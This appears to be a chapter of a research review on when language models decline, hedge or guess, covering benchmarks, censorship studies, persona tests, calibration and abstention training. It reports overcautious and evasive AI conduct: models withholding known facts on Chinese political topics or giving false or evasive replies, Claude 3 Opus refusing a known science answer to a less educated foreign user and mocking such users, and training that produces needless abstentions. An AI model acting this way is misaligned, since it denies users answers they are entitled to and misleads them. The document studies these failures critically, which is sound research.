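A system that searches for documents and passes them to a model with the user's question may supply defective text even when the question is complete. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle such text. It started with 100 questions that the leading models could all answer correctly from a sound passage, then used language models to add flaws. For example, one original passage states that the East India Company gained a foothold in India in 1611. The altered passage also mentions the Dutch East India Company, and the new question refers only to "the company".

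The other flaws are contradictions, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail and requests for opinions that facts can't settle. If a version's flaw is mild enough for a careful reader to resolve, the model should answer. Otherwise it should decline and name the flaw.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, declining for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. On a harder version with several documents per question, DeepSeek R1 did best, at 47.4%. These scores are stricter than a count of abstentions, because a model that declined for the wrong reason got no credit. On average, the models classified 82% of the cases where the passage had the wrong level of detail as missing information. That label is reasonable in some cases, such as when a passage gives two people's salaries but the question asks for a city's average income.

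GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer mistakes of one kind tended to make more of the other (correlation −0.78). We would expect this if the models differ mainly in how readily they decline and less in how well they detect flaws.

### Politically sensitive topics

A model may also decline a clear question because its developer, or a government, doesn't want it to answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four models from China and five from the United States 145 questions about Chinese politics. They chose topics from events censored on Chinese social media, reports by Human Rights Watch and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Most of the questions ask for an overview, such as "Please tell me about the reporter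 Gao Yu", so they are broader than SimpleQA's. Pan and Xu generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese for all the models and also in English for all but Ernie Bot.

The table gives results for the Chinese prompts. The last column shows how often a reply failed to convey the key facts. Its figures for Ernie Bot and ChatGLM are calculated from a regression in Pan and Xu's supplement. Where a model has a range, the values come from different temperature settings.

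| Model | Refused | Average length of other replies, in characters | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 337 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 386–425 | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 244–251 | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 447 | about 9% |
| US models | 0–3% | 318–998 | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The US and Chinese models differ greatly in how often they refuse. The difference in reply length is less convincing because it comes mostly from GPT-4o, whose replies averaged almost 1,000 characters. Without GPT-4o, the US models' replies averaged about 390 characters and the Chinese models' about 360.

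The Chinese models refused more often, but the answers they did give were no more reliable. If the last column gives shares of all replies, about 21% of BaiChuan's replies other than refusals and about 34% of DeepSeek's were completely inaccurate. The "completely inaccurate" category includes both false statements and evasion. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Asked about internet censorship, a model replied that the government manages the internet according to law and didn't mention the Great Firewall. SimpleQA's grader would mark the first reply as incorrect but might mark the second as not attempted.

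These results don't show on their own that the models withheld facts they had stored. Chinese censorship removes information from the web, so a model trained on Chinese text may never have learned it. Pan and Xu made several comparisons to examine this:

- **Language.** If gaps in Chinese text were the whole cause, the language of the prompt should matter a great deal. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and US models.
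- **Less sensitive topics.** On 30 questions about topics such as Xi Jinping and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Chinese models refused much less often and the gap with US models shrank.
- **Date of release.** ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before rules of August 2023 that require AI services to restrict political content.

Each comparison has another possible explanation. A model that had never learned a fact in any language might decline in both Chinese and English. The researchers chose the less sensitive topics partly by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them. Chinese training text therefore probably covers those topics better. ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

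The method of counting refusals also blurs the distinction between not knowing and declining for other reasons. The researchers looked for short replies containing phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "I do not know". *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), which measures refusals to discuss political figures, notes the same problem, since some of the replies it counts as refusals say only that the model doesn't know the person.

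Some refusals are hard to explain by ignorance. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. One of ChatGLM's standard refusals was that, as an AI assistant, it could only provide objective information, which is not a claim that it lacked the facts. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important cause but acknowledge that their study can't establish this.

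*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence by changing only the country in each request. Of the ten models it tested, those from China were much more likely to refuse political requests about China than otherwise identical ones about a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse requests that could help people organise, even peacefully and in support of the government. A general lack of skill at such tasks wouldn't produce this pattern. But the requests were for help with political activity, so the result shows that these models selectively withhold help and is only indirect evidence that they selectively withhold facts.

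The same study found that average differences between countries depended on which models were compared, and that in Chinese, models were more likely to deflect instead of refusing outright. A count based on phrases such as "I cannot" would miss many of these evasive replies. US models may also be an imperfect baseline. Fortune (2026) reported on research suggesting that China's information controls may affect them through their training data, though without evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them.

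Declining can be right when an answer would reveal private information or give practical help in causing serious harm. Neither reason applies to a request for basic facts about a well-known journalist or protest. If a developer must block such a topic, an open refusal does less damage than a false or evasive answer, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

### Who seems to be asking

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tests whether models answer the same question differently for different people. The models answered 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, with a short first-person biography before each one. One biography introduces Alexei, who has little schooling, lives in a Russian village and writes broken English, and another introduces a neuroscientist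 from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. For comparison, the models also answered the questions with no biography.

The table gives the share of questions that each model refused, averaged over both question sets.

| User in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| US, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| US, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
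| Foreign, more educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused noticeably more often, and only for foreign users with little education. Neither trait had this effect by itself.

Accuracy also fell for some users. In a comparison of biographies that differed mainly in education and country, Claude's accuracy on SciQ was 95.6% with no biography, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy didn't change significantly. Llama's fell from 88.7% to between 66.0% and 77.0% for all four users, including 67.4% for an educated American, so much of its loss may have come from having any biography in the prompt. The study doesn't report refusals separately for each user, so we can't tell how much of Claude's loss came from declining rather than wrong answers.

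The run without a biography can show when a model withholds an answer it knows. One question asks which type of bomb releases a much larger share of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. Claude correctly answered "nuclear" when given no biography, but for the less educated Russian user it declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. Ignorance can't easily explain this refusal. Someone's schooling or country is also little reason to withhold a science exam answer, though a simpler explanation might help some users.

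In some other replies, Claude seems to have been playing the person in the biography, so a claim of ignorance may have been part of the role. In the longer version of their paper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote one reply that opens with a stage direction about speaking broken English and another that describes the speaker's own limited schooling. When they examined Claude's refusals, the researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of its replies to less educated users, and role-play may account for some of this. They acknowledge that the biographies were exaggerated and that people rarely introduce themselves this way, although chatbots with a memory feature store personal details.

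All three models date from 2024. In a related test from their study of incomplete questions, Sadi and colleagues asked their five newer models 50 harmless medical questions, first without saying who was asking, then as a patient, a physician and a researcher. Answers averaged 188 words when the user wasn't identified and 259 to 268 when they were, but physicians and patients got answers of similar length. In a separate test on safety questions, claiming to be an expert didn't significantly reduce the share of answers with a warning. These tests didn't count refusals or vary the user's education or fluency, so they don't show whether newer models still withhold answers from the users Claude 3 Opus refused most.

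### How the reason for declining affects the scores

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. It now declines 20, for one of several reasons.

| Questions declined | Right answers withheld | Correct | Incorrect | Precision | Score at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60.0% | +20 |
| The 20 it is least sure of | 5 | 55 | 25 | 68.8% | +30 |
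| 20 defective questions | 2 | 58 | 22 | 72.5% | +36 |
| 20 on a sensitive topic it knows as well as the rest | 12 | 48 | 32 | 60.0% | +16 |
| 20 on a sensitive topic it knows fully | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50.0% | 0 |

The attempt rate is 80% in each of the last four rows, and accuracy falls in all of them. Precision rises only if the withheld answers would have been right less often than the model's answers overall. If the model would get C of A attempts right and withholds a of those answers, c of them correct, precision rises only when c / a < C / A. Withholding known facts therefore lowers accuracy, and it can lower precision but not raise it.

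Declining defective questions raises precision in this example. The model may only be better at noticing faults in questions, so the gain doesn't show that it better recognises which facts it has stored. SimpleQA tests the ability to notice faults very little, because it was designed to exclude ambiguous questions.

The usual counts can't show why a model declined. The fourth row, with 48 correct answers, 32 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, describes a model that refuses a topic regardless of what it knows. A cautious model could have the same counts if it declined 20 questions of which it would have got only two right, for a total of 50 right had it answered everything. Both models would have the same accuracy, attempt rate, precision and F-score, but the first would be withholding 12 correct answers and the second two.

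Asking both models again with an instruction never to abstain could distinguish them by showing needless-abstention rates of 60% and 10%. But a model that declines because of policy might keep declining despite the instruction, which would make the measured rate too low. A high rate wouldn't identify the cause either, since a model that declined questions at random would also have a rate of 60%.

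Breaking abstentions down by topic and changing one feature of the prompt at a time would help show why a model declined. Restoring a missing detail tests whether the model declined because the question was incomplete. Changing the country tests whether the topic mattered, and changing the user's biography tests whether the asker did. A standard benchmark run does none of this. For Claude 3 Opus, a run without biographies would have shown a refusal rate of 3.6%, but not the 10.9% rate for foreign users with little education.

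## Whether hedged wording marks the unreliable answers

On SimpleQA, "I think it was Virgil van Dijk" counts as an attempt and gets the same grade as the name alone. But a reader can use the hedge to decide which answers to check if those that begin "I think" are wrong much more often than the rest. The hedge only makes the reader doubt right and wrong answers alike if both groups are wrong about as often.

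### Hedges that models add unprompted

Sadi and colleagues measured this in their study of full and incomplete questions. Their raters marked each answer right or wrong and sorted its wording into three levels. "Hedged" covered phrases such as "I think" and "might", "assertive" covered words such as "definitely", and "qualified" covered the rest, including "likely", "generally" and any plain statement. The prompts didn't ask the models to express doubt, so the hedges are ones an ordinary user might see.

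The table combines the answers to both versions of the questions. The counts follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Wording | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 579 | 390 | 40.2% |
| All attempts | 651 | 518 | 44.3% |

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedged answers were more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and four in ten unhedged answers were wrong.

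Researchers often summarise such a signal with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Here, the wrong answer is the only hedged one in about 22% of pairs, the right answer is the only hedged one in about 8%, and the two tie in about 70%. Adding half of the ties to the 22% gives an AUROC of 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56 using all three levels of wording.

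If a benchmark counted the hedged answers as abstentions, the error rate among attempts would fall from 44.3% to 40.2%, but the models would lose 200 of their 1,169 attempts (17%), including 72 right answers. Dropping 200 answers at random would have left the error rate at about 44%. The largest possible reduction, from dropping 200 wrong answers, would have cut it to 33%, and dropping the hedged answers achieves about a third of that reduction.

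The scoring rule determines whether this trade is worth making. The hedged answers were right 36% of the time, so under a rule that subtracts a penalty for each error, withholding them raises the score only if the penalty is above about 0.56. Withholding them lowers SimpleQA's F-score from 50.3% to 48.5%, because the F-score rises only when the withheld answers are right less than about 25% of the time.

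Hedging was no better at identifying guesses when a question was missing a detail, such as the one about the unnamed chief's tribe. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to full ones, a difference small enough to be chance. They also hedged 16.4% of their right answers to incomplete questions, twice the 8.2% for full ones. They hedged more overall when a detail was missing, but the extra hedges fell on right answers as well as wrong ones. Almost half of the unhedged answers to incomplete questions were wrong.

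Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged less than 18%. Sadi and colleagues don't report how often each model hedged its right answers, so it's unclear whether Gemma 4 was better at spotting its errors or just hedged more overall.

Two features of the study could make hedging look rarer or less useful than it is. The models were instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged extra words such as hedges. The raters also grouped "likely" with plain statements, so some weakly hedged answers count as unhedged.

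### Hedges chosen from a confidence score

Hedges follow accuracy more closely when a separate program chooses them. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, built such a system to handle conflicts between a model's memory and the facts supplied with a question. They took the supplied facts from Wikidata and removed or falsified some of them. The system produces its hedges in four steps:

1. The model reads the question and the supplied facts, and writes short notes on what it knows about them. It does this six times.
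2. A small trained network estimates the chance that each note is true. Its inputs include the number of runs in which the note appeared and the model's own yes-or-no verdict on the note.
3. The system turns this estimate into a confidence score, which is higher for notes that help to answer the question. It labels a note "I am confident" at 0.8 or above, "I believe" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "I am not sure, but possibly" below 0.5.
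4. The model writes an answer that separates what the supplied facts say from what is true "as far as I know", with instructions to match its hedges to the labels.

Because the score depends on usefulness as well as truth, the labels don't correspond to fixed probabilities. For example, a note with an even chance of being true gets "I believe" if it would help answer the question and "I am not sure" if it is peripheral.

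Pham and Tran then checked the "as far as I know" claims from two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Wording in the answer | Qwen: claims | Qwen: right | Llama: claims | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

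For both models, accuracy falls in the order a reader would expect. But Qwen used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers, and only 58.7% of those answers were right. If answers without these phrases are ranked between "I am confident" and "I believe", as their accuracy suggests, the AUROC is about 0.62 for Qwen and 0.63 for Llama, slightly better than the 0.56 for unprompted hedges. Treating "I believe" and "not sure" as abstentions would cut Qwen's error rate from 38% to 36% but remove 8% of its claims. It would cut Llama's error rate from 40% to 33% but remove 29% of its claims.

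The hedges did help the system itself. When Pham and Tran labelled every note "I am confident", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell by 7.1 percentage points with Qwen and 9.3 with Llama. The model that wrote the final answer evidently relied less on notes with a tentative label.

These figures come from the data Pham and Tran used to develop the system, and each of the 675 questions appears with four versions of the supplied facts. The thousands of claims in the table are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. Pham and Tran also didn't compare these hedges with ones the same models would have written unprompted.

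### Stated percentages and repeated answers

A model can also express confidence as a number, or reveal it by how often it gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Wei and colleagues tested both signals on SimpleQA in 2024. For the first, they asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, grouped the answers by that percentage, and compared it with each group's accuracy. A model is calibrated if the two match. Answers with higher percentages were right more often, but accuracy was well below the stated confidence. The larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

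For the second signal, Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and looked at the most frequent answer. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model. In o1-preview the two were roughly equal, so an answer it gave 60 times out of 100 was right about 60% of the time. Frequency matched accuracy more closely than the stated percentages did, and it didn't depend on the model describing its own confidence. However, the method required 100 replies to each question and grouped them by string matching, which could treat "1961" and "August 1961" as different answers and so understate a model's consistency.

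Overstated percentages can still rank answers well. Wei and colleagues didn't report an AUROC for either signal, so their results show which one gave more accurate numbers but not which one better separated right answers from wrong ones.

Pham and Tran report newer figures on this separation, but for notes about single facts rather than complete answers. When they showed the model one of its notes and asked whether it was correct, the probability the model gave to "Yes" separated true notes from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.65. The trained network, which also used repetition across the six runs, reached 0.82 to 0.84.

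Repetition explains only part of this gain, because the network also used the content of the notes and the supplied facts. Without the five extra runs, the system's correct-minus-wrong score fell by 3.7 points with Qwen and 3.3 with Llama. The network also learned from notes that Pham and Tran had labelled true or false with the help of Wikidata. When they applied the network trained on Qwen's notes to Llama's, its AUROC dropped to between 0.66 and 0.69, and they had to retrain it to restore the higher figure. The network's success shows that a program can learn to predict a model's errors, but not that the model can express the same information when it answers.

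Agreement across runs is also an imperfect sign of reliability, because a model that has learned a popular mistake will repeat it every time.

### Whether the wording matches the model's consistency

Hedged wording could fail to mark wrong answers for two reasons. The model may give the same false answer each time, so that repeating the question would reveal no doubt, or its answers may vary from run to run while the wording stays equally firm. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) tested for the second problem by comparing the wording of answers with their consistency instead of their accuracy.

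They gave each answer two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the answer from its wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 further replies to the same question that don't contradict the answer. For a short answer with one claim:

- faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If a model states without hedging that someone was born in 1961 but contradicts this in 8 of 20 further replies, decisiveness is 1, confidence is 0.6 and faithfulness is 0.6. Adding "I think" could raise faithfulness by lowering decisiveness, but it would lower faithfulness if all 20 replies agreed with the first answer.

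Google's Gemini Ultra scored both quantities. Yona and colleagues found that its ratings of common hedges generally agreed with survey data on how people interpret them. On 100 examples, its confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on two sets of factual questions, after removing ambiguous ones. With an ordinary prompt, no model hedged, even though some answers varied considerably between runs. To compare models that differed in consistency, they averaged faithfulness over ten equal bands of confidence. A model that always answers firmly scores 0.5, and the five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with the ordinary prompt.

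They then told the models to hedge when uncertain. The highest faithfulness score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about often obscure subjects, but that score fell to 0.53 when the prompt also contained examples of firm and hedged answers. GPT-4 reached 0.63 with the examples. On questions that people had typed into a search engine, no score exceeded 0.59. Telling the models to hedge also raised the share of questions they declined from 1% to 10% on average, and the faithfulness scores exclude these questions.

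A score above 0.5 doesn't show that a model hedges the right answers. If a model worded every answer so that readers gave it a 50% chance of being right, decisiveness would differ from confidence by 0.25 on average across the bands. The model would score 0.75, higher than any result in the study, even though its wording carried no information. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence, and Yona and colleagues found it to be weak even for two of their best-scoring combinations of model and prompt. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and firmly stated some that they often contradicted.

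This study is from 2024, so it can't establish how well current models match their wording to their consistency. Sadi and colleagues tested newer models but didn't carry out the repeated questioning they had planned. They found that hedges were a poor guide to errors, but they can't show whether the models would repeat their firmly worded errors if asked again.

### What readers do with a hedge

Even an informative hedge helps only if people act on it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 participants answered medical questions, either alone or with replies from a fictional search engine built on a language model. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered participants' confidence in the system and made them less likely to agree with its answers. Lower agreement is an improvement only if people reject wrong answers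 more than right ones. Yona and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that hedging can reduce overreliance, which means accepting a system's wrong answers.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
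| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People reacted to these phrases far more strongly than the accuracy of unprompted hedged answers seems to justify. The hedged answers that Sadi and colleagues collected were right 36% of the time and the unhedged ones 60%, a gap of 24 points. People's reliance on an answer differed by 84 points between "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "I'm sure it's". The two studies aren't directly comparable, because "I think" is probably milder than "I'm not sure, maybe". But if people ignore answers with hedges like "I think", they lose many correct answers while still trusting most of the wrong ones.

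On the other hand, people may miss indirect wording. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines cases where a user's question contains a false statement and the model softens its correction or mixes it with praise. Like an evasive reply, a soft correction such as "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" hints that the claim is false without plainly saying so.

The experiment in *Pushback in a Haystack* had 300 paid online participants, 100 each with English, German and Chinese as their first language. Each participant rated the accuracy of five false statements on a five-point scale, before and after reading a model's reply to each statement. To hide the purpose, the researchers presented the task as choosing search terms for a student. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of reply: explicit correction, indirect correction, affirmation followed by indirect correction,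 or affirmation only.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably moved the ratings towards "inaccurate". Even then, many participants remained unconvinced or undecided.

| After reading the reply, ratings that called the statement inaccurate | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect correction | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit correction | 46.7% | 43.8% |

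By contrast, the Chinese speakers showed a significant change only after affirmation followed by indirect correction. An even split would put just 25 people in each group for each language, and individual reactions varied widely. The statements also differed across the three languages, and the Chinese speakers had more education on average, so the contrast may not come from language.

The researchers used real, unedited replies from several models. This makes the replies realistic, but those with explicit corrections may also have contained clearer explanations. Length probably mattered as well. Replies to such requests averaged about 47 lines, with only two or three lines of correction. The researchers chose replies in which the key wording appeared in the first fifth, but participants looking for search terms could still easily have skipped it. A hedge in a one-line answer to a factual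 question is much harder to miss, so these results apply mainly to longer replies.

### Whether a hedged answer should have its own grade

SimpleQA's three grades give a developer no reason to improve hedging. A model that adds "I think" to exactly its wrong answers scores the same as one that adds it at random or never, although the first would be far more useful. A separate grade for hedged answers would show the difference.

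The main drawback is that people disagree about what counts as a hedge. When Sadi and colleagues' raters first coded the wording, they agreed with a kappa of only 0.498, compared with 0.853 for whether an answer was correct. They reread the definitions and coded the wording again, this time with perfect agreement. Two people can therefore settle on a common rule, but another pair might settle on a different one and report a different hedging rate.

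Automatic graders have the same difficulty. For *Pushback in a Haystack*, two English speakers and a language model labelled the same replies. The two people agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on explicit corrections and 0.80 on indirect ones. The model's agreement with them was 0.86 and 0.79 on explicit corrections but only 0.69 and 0.66 on indirect ones. In German it fell as low as 0.55. Labelling corrections of a user's claim differs from labelling hedges on a short answer, but both require judging how much doubt a phrase conveys.

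A separate grade could also create a bad incentive. If a hedge reduced the penalty for a wrong answer and cost nothing on a right one, a model would do best to hedge everything. The hedge has to reduce the reward as well. For example, an unhedged answer could earn 1 point if right and lose 3 if wrong, while a hedged answer earned or lost half a point. With q again the chance of being right, the average scores are:

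- unhedged answer: q − 3(1 − q)
- hedged answer: 0.5q − 0.5(1 − q)
- abstention: 0

A model should then abstain when q is below 50%, hedge when it is between 50% and 83%, and answer without a hedge when it is above 83%. Under this rule, the 200 hedged answers in Sadi and colleagues' study would have scored −28 points, so the models would have scored higher by abstaining on all of them.

This rule makes the score depend on the least reliable label. A safer choice is to keep the usual grades and record separately whether each attempt contains a hedge. Mistakes in the hedge label would not affect accuracy, attempt rate or precision, and readers could still compare the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers. Developers should publish both error rates and the share of answers that are hedged, because a low error rate among unhedged answers means little if the model hedges nearly everything.

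## How training raises or lowers the attempt rate

Developers train a language model in stages, any of which can change how readily it answers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how texts continue. Fine-tuning then adjusts it with examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Released models differ in all of these stages at once, so the best evidence comes from mathematical analysis and from experiments that change one part of a single model's training.

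### Pretraining

Someone who writes "She was born on" usually knows the date. A model that imitates such text will add a date too, whether or not the right one was in its training data. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

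The proof links writing answers to judging them. The model judges a list of answers, half of them valid ones from the training data and half of them errors picked at random. It counts an answer as valid if it gives that answer a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when writing answers is at least about twice its error rate when judging them. If the training data never gave someone's birthday, nothing distinguishes the right date from the wrong ones, so on average the model misjudges half of the answers about that person. Doubling that half means that the model's error rate when writing answers is at least about the share of questions that concern such people.

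The facts seen once serve only to estimate the share of facts the model never saw. The method, which goes back to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of items that have appeared once so far. A model could remember every birthday it saw once and still make errors on the birthdays it never saw.

For N training examples and at least w possible wrong answers to each question, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

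- error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model and the training text produce the answers that the model rates as probable. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each, if the share seen once is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.9% after a billion training examples but only 7.7% after a million.

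Even when the training text includes abstentions, the problem remains. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model whose error rate almost matches the bound. It memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains exactly as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses at random. The model has learned how often people say "I don't know" but not when to say it itself, so its attempt rate reflects what the writers knew.

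The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the facts follow no pattern, that each fact has only one wording and that test questions resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when some of these assumptions fail. The bound is uninformative about facts that appear many times, such as capital cities. It also doesn't explain invented references to publications, which they suggest may come from a poor model of facts that the text repeats. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between errors and facts that appear only once in training.

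An earlier version of the result, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier bound is vacuous when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

A finished model can still avoid errors. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make none, but it would be poorly calibrated in the sense that its output would no longer match its training text. Later training can therefore reduce errors by making the model match that text less closely.

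### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model a correct answer to every question, including those it couldn't have answered itself, so the model may learn to guess. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first asked the pretrained model each training question once. They labelled the question as known if the reply matched the reference answer and unknown if it didn't. In one variant, they kept the answers to the known questions and replaced the others with phrases such as "The answer is unknown".

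The table gives results for this variant with Meta's LLaMA-13B. ParaRel asks short factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The last column shows results for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning, when it answers every question.

| Test | Attempt rate | Precision | Correct | Correct after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
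| ParaRel, topics used in training | 44.0% | 87.1% | 38.3% | 66.5% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 30.2% | 76.1% | 23.0% | 41.8% |
| MMLU, topics used in training | 42.5% | 57.5% | 24.4% | 43.0% |
| MMLU, new topics | 48.3% | 67.3% | 32.5% | 51.2% |

Precision rose on every test, but the model gave between 18 and 28 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. On the ParaRel topics used in training, the pretrained model had been right on 78.5% of the questions that the new model attempted and on only about 12% of those it declined. However, the model with ordinary fine-tuning must have answered at least 40% of the declined questions correctly, so by that standard many of the abstentions were needless. A single failed reply from a pretrained model is weak evidence that it lacks the fact, because it may not yet be good at answering in the expected form.

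In the main variant of R-Tuning, Zhang, Diao and colleagues kept every reference answer and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to it. They could then rank the model's answers by confidence and average the precision over all thresholds, which compares methods across the whole trade-off between precision and attempt rate. R-Tuning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The 13B model gained between 10 and 17 points on three of the four tests, but no other gain exceeded 2.3 points. There is therefore good evidence of higher precision at equal attempt rates only for the 13B model, the largest tested.

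Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, repeated the method on newer models with a stricter definition of an unknown question. They sampled 256 replies to each question and labelled the question unknown only if every reply was wrong. They also tested RFT, an adaptation of an older technique, which trains the model on its own chains of reasoning. They chose chains that ended in "I don't know" for unknown questions and chains that reached the right answer for the others.

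This table gives results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, which the models answered without supporting documents. The attempt rates and precision are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers. The last two rows show results for reinforcement learning.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: attempt rate | Qwen2.5-7B: precision | Llama 3.1 8B: attempt rate | Llama 3.1 8B: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
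| None beyond the released model | 78.7% | 38.9% | 84.6% | 47.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 24.3% | 100% | 28.9% |
| R-Tuning | 36.4% | 39.8% | 65.3% | 39.5% |
| RFT | 76.6% | 39.0% | 88.5% | 45.6% |
| Binary reward | 99.8% | 35.4% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Three-way reward | 33.6% | 74.1% | 55.0% | 70.4% |

R-Tuning more than halved Qwen's attempt rate but left its precision almost unchanged, as declining questions at random would have. It looks better compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which made both models answer every question and lowered their accuracy. RFT hardly changed either model.

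R-Tuning also affected questions unlike those in its training data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the released Llama model got 83.0% right, but after R-Tuning it abstained on 91.3%, so the released model had solved at least 81% of the problems that the R-Tuned model declined. But ordinary fine-tuning also cut accuracy on GSM8K, to 16.3%, so R-Tuning may have made the model worse at solving the problems as well as more likely to abstain.

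### Rewards for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the reward plays the part of a scoring rule. Wei, Yang and colleagues compared two rewards on the same models and questions:

- binary reward: +1 for a correct answer, −1 for anything else
- three-way reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer

The binary reward scores an abstention the same as an error, so a guess can raise the reward but never lower it. The three-way reward has an error penalty of p = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

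The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Under the three-way reward, an abstention scores zero, which is above average when wrong replies outnumber right ones, so training makes abstaining more likely. When right replies outnumber wrong ones, training makes it less likely. Training therefore adjusts to what the model can answer at the time, whereas R-Tuning fixes its labels in advance.

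The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. Llama attempted 15.4 more questions per 100, which added 2.7 right answers and 12.7 wrong ones.

The three-way reward lowered the attempt rate, but it raised precision much more than random abstention would have. If the released Llama model had cut its attempt rate to 55% by dropping answers at random, its precision would have stayed at 47%. If it had dropped only wrong answers, its precision would have reached 73%. The trained model reached 70%. For Qwen, precision would have been 39% with answers dropped at random and 91% with only wrong answers dropped, and the trained model reached 74%.

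Qwen attempted similar shares of the questions after R-Tuning (36.4%) and with the three-way reward (33.6%), but its precision was 39.8% after R-Tuning and 74.1% with the three-way reward. Choosing better which questions to attempt can't fully explain the difference, because the model with the three-way reward also answered more of all the questions correctly (24.9% against 14.5%).

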